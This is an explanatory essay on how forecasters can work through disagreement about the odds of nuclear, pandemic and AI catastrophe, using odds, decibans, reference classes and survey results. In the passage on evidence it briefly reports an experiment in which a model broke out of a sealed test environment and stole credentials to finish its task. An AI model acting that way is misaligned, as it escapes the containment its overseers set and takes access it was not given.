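# Methods for Working Through Disagreement about the Probability of Catastrophe

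## What people disagree about when they give different odds of catastrophe

People who study nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often state the danger as a probability, such as 2% by 2050 or one in ten within a decade. They can't calculate these probabilities from past cases, because the events have never happened, or never on the scale that matters. The numbers are judgements, and informed people who have read the same arguments give estimates that differ tenfold or a hundredfold. Statisticians, psychologists and forecasting researchers have developed procedures for working through such disputes. In some, two people break their disagreement into parts or look for earlier events about which they make different predictions. In others, opponents hold an organised exchange or bet money on the answer. All of these procedures rely on a little probability theory and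 on knowing what each number is the probability of.

### Probability, odds and evidence

A probability here is a degree of belief. Someone who gives 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in war within ten years isn't reporting a frequency, since there is only one such decade. One way to make the number precise is to compare it with a lottery. At 5%, this person would be indifferent between winning a prize if a nuclear weapon is used in that period and winning the same prize if they draw the one marked ball from an urn of twenty.

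Evidence ought to move the number. The probability before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so that 5% becomes 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is then a single multiplication:

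posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, P(*H* given *E*) equals P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*). Dividing this equation by the corresponding one for "not *H*" cancels P(*E*) and gives the rule.

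Suppose an arms-control treaty lapses. Our forecaster thinks a lapse is 60% likely if nuclear weapons are going to be used within the decade, and 30% likely if not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of nuclear use rise from 1:19 to 2:19, and the probability from 5% to about 9.5%. If the forecaster had thought a lapse 90% likely in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the probability should stay at 5%, however alarming the news.

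Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence and is usually measured in decibans. A factor of ten is 10 decibans, and a factor of two is about 3. A person who starts at 1% and sees two independent pieces of evidence of 10 decibans each ends just above 50%. The weights add this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten researchers who repeat one argument don't supply ten times its weight.

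A prior of exactly zero is a special case, since zero odds stay at zero whatever anyone multiplies them by.

### How far apart the published estimates are

Some of the lowest current figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (FRI, 2026) reports that the experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe of that size a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

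AI researchers as a group give higher odds, though on a different question. The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline. Its 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. The median among the 1,321 who answered this question was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, the mean was 18.3%, and about half of the respondents gave at least 10%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The commentator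 Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of that round as 1% and 25%. Those quartiles differ by a factor of 33 in odds, and roughly half of the respondents gave answers at or outside them.

Survey estimates depend a good deal on who answers. Only about 10% of the people invited to the 2024 round responded, and the organisers suspect that it underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range. Those people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their median is weak evidence about anyone else. Wording seems to have mattered less in this case. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* on the survey method that four versions of the extinction question drew similar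 medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%.

The highest figures come from people who work, or used to work, at AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, backed the warning with his own estimate. The Jerusalem Post, in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, reported an estimate from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called the level of risk "ridiculously high". Two more estimates appear in a note to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

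| Who | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
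| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

These are personal statements, and some are a single line on social media. Hubinger was not speaking for Anthropic, and later added that the risk from today's models is low, as the Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'*. Williams's 70% is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another has happened. A person could accept that 70%, think regulation is 80% likely and certain to prevent catastrophe, and put the overall probability at 14%.

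Differences in definition like these don't explain the whole spread. Hubinger's number is for extinction within a decade, while the expert panel's 2% is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. On definitions alone, Hubinger's number should be lower because it covers a far worse outcome and a shorter period, but it is at least five times higher.

The same problem arises with risks other than AI. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.8% that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an *existential* catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a similar period. Here too, the larger number is for the worse outcome. Experts also still worry about older dangers. The FRI panel gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. The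 institute found that, in a scenario where AI progresses slowly, the median expert attributes only about 30% of the total risk to AI and the rest to nuclear war, pandemics and other causes.

### What a factor of 208 is made of

One unusually well-documented gap comes from a structured exchange between people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In odds, the two medians are 0.25 and about 0.0012, which differ by a factor of about 208, or 23 decibans.

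Describing the disagreement as 23 decibans is more useful than describing it as twenty percentage points. Estimates of 0.12% and 0.012% differ tenfold, but only by about 0.1 percentage points. The bigger advantage is that 23 decibans is a sum, so one can ask what goes into it.

Two people who find the evidence about AI equally strong can still give different odds of catastrophe because they started from different priors. One might start from how often a more capable group has displaced a less capable one, and the other from how often a new technology has wiped out humanity, which is never. Each has picked a reference class, a set of past cases to treat as comparable, and used the frequency of the outcome in that class as a starting point. More news about AI won't close this gap as long as they both interpret it the same way. They have to argue about which past cases are relevant, and how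 much.

The two sides might instead share a prior and read the evidence differently. If both start at 1%, the concerned side must think that the evidence as a whole favours catastrophe by a factor of about 25 to reach 20%, and the sceptics must think that it counts against catastrophe by a factor of about 8 to reach 0.12%. They could end up this far apart without any single large dispute, because a difference of slightly less than a factor of three on each of five independent pieces of evidence would be enough.

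The Financial Express describes an experiment in which a model broke out of a simulated sealed-off test environment and stole credentials to finish its task. A worried reader may think this much more likely in a world where people eventually lose control of AI than in one where they don't. A sceptic may answer that researchers who look for bad behaviour under artificial conditions will find some in either world, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The optimists described in the Los Angeles Times rely on different evidence. They argue that people have generally fixed dangerous problems as they emerged, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. The way forward is to take each piece of evidence in turn and ask both sides how likely it would be if catastrophe is coming and how likely it would be if it isn't.

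The remaining possibility is that the two sides are answering different questions. FRI also asked its panel about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave that a 62% chance. The same panel gave a 2% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. Two people who agree about the risks could therefore give odds that differ by a factor of about 80 because they have different thresholds in mind.

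Experts can appear to disagree when studies define catastrophe differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 specialists, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. These odds are far higher than the estimate of 0.3% by 2030, but they measure something different. In its announcement of the results, the University of Queensland (2026) describes "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, and the figures assume that no one acts to reduce the risk. Disagreements of this kind are the easiest to deal with, since the parties only have to rewrite the question until they are both answering the same one. In the exchange that produced the factor of 208, both groups answered the same question, so most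 of the 23 decibans between them presumably comes from differences in priors and evidence.

The line between the prior and the evidence is partly a matter of convention. A forecaster can include eighty years without a nuclear war in the prior as background, or count it as evidence against the danger. Two people who treat it differently will seem to disagree about both the prior and the strength of the evidence, even though they agree on the posterior. Before they compare priors, they need to establish what each of them counts as already known.

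### Why waiting does not settle it

A simpler way to settle disagreements about most forecasts is to wait and see who is right. The economist Tim Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for measuring the accuracy of expert predictions, tests a forecast by tying it to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting.

Researchers then look at calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about one time in ten. It isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives every day the yearly average chance of rain is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The Brier score also rewards making that distinction. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many forecasts, and lower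 is better. It also encourages honesty, because someone who believes *q* and reports *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

If 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe, the concerned forecaster, who said 20%, scores 0.04, and the sceptic, who said 0.12%, scores practically 0. The sceptic's score is better, but this is weak evidence, because the concerned forecaster also gave that outcome an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 0.9988 divided by 0.8, which is about 1.25, or one deciban. The forecasters are 23 decibans apart, so seventy-odd years of waiting would settle very little of their dispute. If every century carried the same independent risk, it would take 21 uneventful centuries to build up a factor of 100 in the sceptic's favour. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the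 concerned forecaster by a factor of about 167, but there might be no survivors to use it.

Forecasts with shorter deadlines can be checked sooner, but the result doesn't add much information. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and another gives zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, the second person will have given that outcome only 1.11 times the probability the first did (100% versus 90%), so it would be a misreading to call the 10% forecast refuted.

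Harford thinks people might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses of money or life, which they can observe, but how much they can learn is disputed. Some forecasters on the FRI panel wrote that they expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who thinks this way could lower their estimate for 2100 after an AI accident that killed fifty people, while another panellist could raise theirs.

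## Stating the disagreement so that it can be measured

The first step is to deal with differences of definition. Before two people compare their probabilities of catastrophe, they can write the question down together and settle five points:

1. The event: how many people must die, how quickly, and whether a collapse counts if the survivors later recover.
2. The cause: what part AI, a pathogen or a government must have played.
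3. The date by which it must happen.
4. Society's response: whether the forecaster should allow for laws, treaties and safety work that people may yet adopt, or suppose that there won't be any.
5. The answer scale: percentages, odds or "1 in X".

Before any argument, each side then privately answers several versions of the question that vary the severity of the event, the date, and so on. Comparing the answers helps to show where the sides disagree. It also catches mistakes, since nobody can coherently give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100. Recording the answers makes it harder for anyone to adjust the definition later to suit their side.

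### Fixing the event, the cause and the response

The question in the 2023 exchange that produced the factor of 208 was unusually complete. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted as a catastrophe either extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A catastrophe would count as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed that it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

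That test of causation is broad. A sceptic with the alias Blake noted that a nuclear war would probably count if AI had caused it by shifting the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that it would play a part in almost any disaster short of an asteroid strike. Another forecaster might classify the same war as a nuclear risk, and the two would then seem to disagree about AI even though they expected the same future.

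Participants worked with these definitions for eight weeks, and a few still changed their forecasts because of the question rather than any evidence. One sceptic raised a forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, a change of almost 5 decibans, after noticing that a collapse before 2100 counts even if extinction follows much later. The same person then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that output below $1 trillion implied the deaths of about 85% of humanity. Another sceptic had typed the wrong number of zeros.

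People also forget to include society's response. One concerned participant went from 21% to 18% after realising that their original model had left out regulation. The difference can be much larger when the question itself excludes a response. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a median of 70% after the event at Harvard, but that figure is for extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded" AI development. It is a conditional forecast, like Marcus Williams's figure for a world without regulation.

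### How the gap changes with the definition

Both groups in the 2023 exchange answered several versions of the question. The last two columns below give the ratio between their median odds, first as a factor and then in decibans.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 | 23 |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 | 17 |
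| Any of six bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 | 8 |
| Any of the six within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 | 2 |

Three of the six outcomes are human extinction, whether through human misuse of AI, through an AI's deliberate action, or by accident. The fourth is a fall in population to below half its 2023 level. The last two are collapses in well-being, one through misuse and one without human intent. Well-being means how people in the median country rate their lives out of ten. The threshold for collapse was 4, and the figure for 2020–2022 was about 5.7.

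When the event changes from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median rises by about half and the sceptics' rises eightfold. So around 6 of the 23 decibans seem to come from disagreement about whether a disaster that kills most people would also kill the rest or prevent a recovery. The comparison is inexact, because a slow decline to extinction would count as an existential catastrophe but not as a five-year disaster. Most of the gap remains, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a few people would survive.

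The thousand-year figures suggest that much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics' medians were 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. If humanity reaches 2100 without any of the six outcomes, the medians imply that the sceptics would then be more worried than the concerned group about the rest of the millennium, with a probability of roughly 24% compared with 8%.

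This calculation is rough because each group had only eleven members and medians for separate periods needn't add up (the sceptics' three come to almost 40%, not 30%). A small gap on a broad question also doesn't show that the two sides agree, since almost any two people will give similar probabilities if the list of bad outcomes is long enough and the deadline late enough. The two sides can use the broad versions to see what they disagree about, but they still have to argue about the narrow one.

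The threshold matters for risks in general, not only for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and superforecasters gave 9%, a factor of 2.5 in odds. For human extinction they gave 6% and 1%, a factor of about 6. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for jzima's 2017 question on human extinction by 2100 was 1% in October 2025. Forecasters there gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period.

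### The answer scale

Lay people's answers can depend more on the scale than on anything else in the question. As a comparison for the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, FRI showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

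In odds, the drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million is about 59 decibans, more than twice the distance between the concerned and sceptical groups. But the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed both the answer format and the examples, so the low answers could come from the "1 in X" format or from the examples, most of which seem to have been of rare events. Readers commenting on FRI's announcement proposed separating the two effects by pairing percentages with examples of rare events and "1 in X" with examples of common ones.

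It isn't clear how far the effect extends to specialists. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected it to be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much weaker among experts and still change their estimates drastically. The AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave similar medians under four different wordings, but that comparison didn't test the effect of the scale. A sensible precaution is to ask for the probability on both scales, so that a forecaster who gives 1% on one and 1 in 100,000 on the other has to decide which they mean.

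FRI gave its expert panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each one as the best match for what had happened. FRI then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance, even though panelists hadn't given a probability for each scenario.

In November 2025 a critic objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't a 55% chance of winning. A panelist who was 51% sure of an unmistakable leap in AI by 2030, and otherwise expected almost no progress, might answer either 51% or 100%. FRI accepted the objection and rewrote the result. In the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

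The critic also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress to be the lowest option. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A co-author of the report replied that panelists were choosing the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The co-author agreed that FRI should state the "best match" condition when presenting the results, but defended the voting format because it lets the organisers reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective measure.

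### Sorting what is left

Once both sides are answering the same question on the same scale, they can sort their remaining disagreements by the kind of premise in dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, distinguish five kinds: definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, and value judgements.

Two people who give 10% and 1% for "a nuclear catastrophe by 2050" may define the term differently. Only one of them may count the use of a single battlefield weapon, for example. They may also disagree about how close past false alarms came to a launch (a fact), whether arsenals will grow (a forecast) and whether a first strike would escalate (a causal claim). They may differ morally over whether deterrence is worth the risk. That affects what they think governments should do, but it shouldn't affect the probability they give to an event they define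 in the same way.

The definition can also depend on moral judgements. Rosenberg and colleagues ruled that it would not be an existential catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital beings. A forecaster who regards that outcome as extinction needs a second version of the question.

Koçak and colleagues used their five categories to analyse what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled the results. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. When two conclusions were inconsistent, the models looked for the premises that clashed. They labelled a clash a "root" if it would remain after the speakers settled the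 others.

One comparison was between the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. The models identified three root disagreements. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy doesn't. LeCun thinks many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. They also disagree about whether people's history of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk of this kind. Four other disagreements followed from the one about gradual progress.

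Across all contradictory pairs, an average of 40.1% of the roots were causal, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were present facts, and 11.1% were values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. But for AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements.

Each category of disagreement calls for a different remedy. People can resolve a factual dispute by collecting data and a definitional one by translating between the two usages. Causal disputes require research and critical tests, and disputes over forecasts take time to resolve. If people disagree about values, more information probably won't help, and they have to negotiate.

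The percentages give every disagreement equal weight, but a single causal dispute could account for 15 of the 23 decibans while ten others account for almost none. The share for definitions is probably also too low, because the models looked for incompatible claims about the same proposition and excluded the 18% of opposing pairs that didn't truly contradict each other. Some of the speakers in those pairs may have been using the same words in different senses.

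Two people could also agree on every premise of an argument and still differ about how far to trust it, a disagreement that doesn't fit easily into the five categories. In the 2023 exchange, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting.

### Whether to ask for a single probability

Some critics deny that any valid method exists for producing such probabilities. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a more moderate proposal in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn thinks a single number mixes up randomness with ignorance, and recommends adding two measures, Belief and Plausibility, from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical alternative to probability.

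In Lohn's example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Extrapolating from the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance about the other three sides.

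An expert on AI risk can answer with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn converts these numbers to a probability using C / (C + N).

A sceptic and a concerned expert could hold the same Belief in catastrophe and give very different probabilities. Lohn takes the medians from the start of the 2023 exchange, 0.1% and 25%. The sceptic might have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned expert [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe, but the sceptic would think there is a good case against it, while the concerned expert would think almost nothing is known either way. That would be a very different disagreement from the one people usually imagine. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so we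 can't tell whether they disagreed in this way.

The result of combining experts' opinions also depends on whether the probability they don't assign to catastrophe represents ignorance or certainty that nothing will happen. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance for both, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remainder is certainty that nothing will happen, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and conflict over the other 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is an important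 shortcoming. Neither rule suits experts who have all read the same articles, since their opinions aren't independent.

The obvious reply is that people who have to act can't avoid using a probability. Suppose a government could buy complete protection against a catastrophe for 1% of what the catastrophe would cost. If it cares only about expected losses, it should pay when the probability is above 1%. That threshold lies between the concerned expert's Belief of 0.05% and Plausibility of 99.85%, so the triplet doesn't determine whether the government should pay. If the government pays, it is acting as though the probability were above 1%, and if it doesn't, as though it were below.

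Converting the triplet into a probability doesn't solve this problem, because there is more than one way to do it. Lohn's formula ignores I, so [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both become 25%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes is just as simple, but would turn the second triplet into 49.9%.

The reply seems right about the final decision, but the extra numbers can still help in deciding whether to find out more first. A 25% estimate based on plenty of evidence won't move much after one more study, whereas one based on almost nothing might. Forecasters can convey this difference and still give probabilities. Rowe and Beard, in a working paper for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, suggest reporting measures of confidence alongside the probabilities. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong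 the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

Considering the decision can also show that part of the dispute doesn't affect it. One sceptic in the 2023 exchange wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, since both were far too high. If a measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%, forecasters who give 1% and 25% can both support it without resolving their disagreement. Forecasters who give 0.12% and 20% would still disagree about the measure, because 0.12% is below that threshold.

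## Choosing a starting probability from reference classes

Two people who have agreed on a question each need a starting probability, and they usually take it from a reference class. But every case belongs to many classes. An insurer pricing a young driver's policy could use the accident records of other young drivers, people in the same town, or people with old cars, and those records differ. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem.

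Two people who disagree can reduce bias by choosing their reference classes before they calculate any probabilities, because someone who already knows the answers will tend to find reasons for the convenient one. They first list every class that either of them considers relevant, and write down what makes a case comparable so that they can't later drop a case they dislike. They then calculate a probability from each class. Each person divides 100% of the weight among the classes, according to how closely each one resembles the case in dispute, and takes the weighted average as a prior. They also keep the separate figures, since later evidence may favour one class over another.

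### A nuclear example

Suppose we ask at the end of 2026 whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in war before the end of 2100. The obvious reference class is the 81 years since 1945. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in any of those years, so the raw frequency is zero, which is useless as a prior.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession avoids an estimate of zero. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This formula follows from Bayes' rule if one starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With no uses in 81 years, the probability for next year is 1/83, or 1.2%.

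It is tempting to apply 1/83 to each of the next 74 years, which gives a 59% chance of at least one use. That is too high, because it treats the rate as known. Each further quiet year would lower the estimate, to 1/84, then 1/85, and so on. The probability of getting through all 74 years is therefore

82/83 × 83/84 × … × 155/156 = 82/156

and the probability of at least one use is 74/156, or about 47%.

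In general, after *n* trials without the event, the rule gives a probability of *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) that it will occur at least once in the next *m* trials. This is roughly the fraction of all *n* + *m* trials that are still to come. Counting in months instead of years makes little difference, since 74 future years after 81 quiet ones give 47%, while 888 future months after 972 quiet ones give 48%.

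The assumption that all rates are equally likely affects the result. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting distribution, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 1. The formula becomes (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1), which halves the probability for next year to 1/164 and lowers the probability by 2100 to 28%. We can't use the 81 years of data to choose between the rules, because each rule expresses an opinion that someone held before looking at the data.

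The table adds two other classes. One covers only the years since the Soviet Union broke up, and the other adds 1945, counted as a single year in which a country used nuclear weapons.

| Class | Years with use | Next year, Laplace | By 2100, Laplace | Next year, Jeffreys | By 2100, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2026 | 0 of 81 | 1.2% | 47% | 0.6% | 28% |
| 1992–2026 | 0 of 35 | 2.7% | 67% | 1.4% | 43% |
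| 1945–2026 | 1 of 82 | 2.4% | 72% | 1.8% | 62% |

The estimate in the second row is higher because the narrower class has fewer quiet years to count, which gives the starting assumption more influence. The rise doesn't mean that the recent period was more dangerous. A person might choose the narrower class because they think the world has become safer since the Cold War, and still get a higher estimate. Narrowing a class makes the cases more alike but leaves less data, and 35 years is too short a record to establish a very low rate.

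Whether to count 1945 depends on what makes a year comparable. If the relevant feature is that an attacker has to fear nuclear retaliation, 1945 doesn't belong, since only the United States had the bomb. But that criterion also excludes 1946 to 1949, which raises the first figure from 47% to 49%. Others may think the danger comes from crises rather than the passing of time. Someone who counts ten serious crises since 1945 and expects ten more by 2100 gets 48% from Laplace's rule, and someone who expects twenty gets 65%. Two people with these estimates can argue about how many crises to expect instead of about nuclear war in general.

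A person who gives the three rows weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and weights the two rules equally, gets a prior of 49%. The six figures for 2100 range from 28% to 72%, about a sevenfold difference in odds, or 8 decibans. The person can then use likelihood ratios to update the prior on evidence about treaties or arsenals.

All of these numbers are probabilities of nuclear use, which includes the use of a single battlefield weapon, rather than probabilities of a catastrophe. If our forecaster thinks that one use in ten would lead to a war that kills a tenth of humanity, the 49% probability of use becomes about a 5% probability of catastrophe. The forecaster can't base the one in ten on a historical frequency, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

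### AI and the choice between technologies and species

In the 2023 exchange, the two groups used different reference classes. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans came.

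Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics a median of 2450.

A sceptic might estimate the probability from the record of past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule gives 1% after 98 such technologies and 0.1% after 998. The sceptics' median of 0.12% would require about 830. In the nuclear example the choice of unit cancelled out, because past and future were both measured in years. Here the future is a single trial, so the estimate depends heavily on whether electricity counts as one technology or fifty.

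Another candidate is the set of past scares in which informed people feared that a technology would destroy the world. Physicists in the 1940s considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some people later worried that a particle collider would create a dangerous black hole. These cases resemble the AI debate more closely than ordinary inventions such as the bicycle do, but there are too few of them to justify a reassuringly low probability. After five false alarms, the probability of catastrophe in the sixth scare would be 1/7, or 14%.

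The species class is no easier to count, because the frequency of extinction can be close to 100% or quite low depending on which animals one includes. All other human species are extinct. Australia and the Americas lost most of their large mammals, but Africa kept most of its own, and most mammal species overall survived the spread of humans.

Intelligence also may not make these cases comparable. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity and extrapolating from animals to humans to AI, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that abilities tend to rise and fall together in rats, primates and birds, and that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Alexander also argues that a comparison can be vague in close cases but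 clear in others, as when we call a cruise ship bigger than a person.

Alexander's reply seems good enough to establish that an AI could be more intelligent than people in a meaningful sense. But greater intelligence isn't enough to justify using the species class, because humans killed off large animals by hunting them and taking over their land. A forecaster would want to use the class to learn, among other things, whether AI systems would compete with humans for anything, but they have to assume part of the answer to use the class at all.

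The other side has the same problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that this groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that, unlike those earlier technologies, AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. If that is right, normal technologies are a poor reference class, but anyone who uses that class would first have to be persuaded that the loop will happen. The disagreement is now about a causal claim rather than a choice of class, which is progress because evidence can bear on it.

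Online forecasters call the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". One way to end it is to give each class a weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the species class implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, allowing for the species that survived, and that the technology class implies 0.1%. A person who gives the species class 40% of the weight and the technology class the rest gets a prior of 20%, the concerned group's median. A person who gives the species class 1% gets 0.6%, five times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. To reach 0.12% from the classes alone, they would have to give the species class a weight of about 1 in 2,500.

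That is a lot of confidence that the other side has chosen the wrong comparison. A sceptic can reply that 1% is a generous weight for an analogy. If we gave every frightening story 1%, we would have to worry about aliens invading and about the people running our simulation switching it off. The sceptic may also have evidence that lowers the probability from 0.6% to 0.12%. Either reply is more useful than another reference class, because the concerned side can then see what to argue about next.

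The weight on each class is worth recording along with the final probability, because updating on new evidence can require both. Suppose the person at 0.6% learns something that is 20 times as likely if the species class is the better guide, perhaps that AI systems from many developers seize resources whenever they can. The weight on that class rises from 1% to about 17%, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 8.5%.

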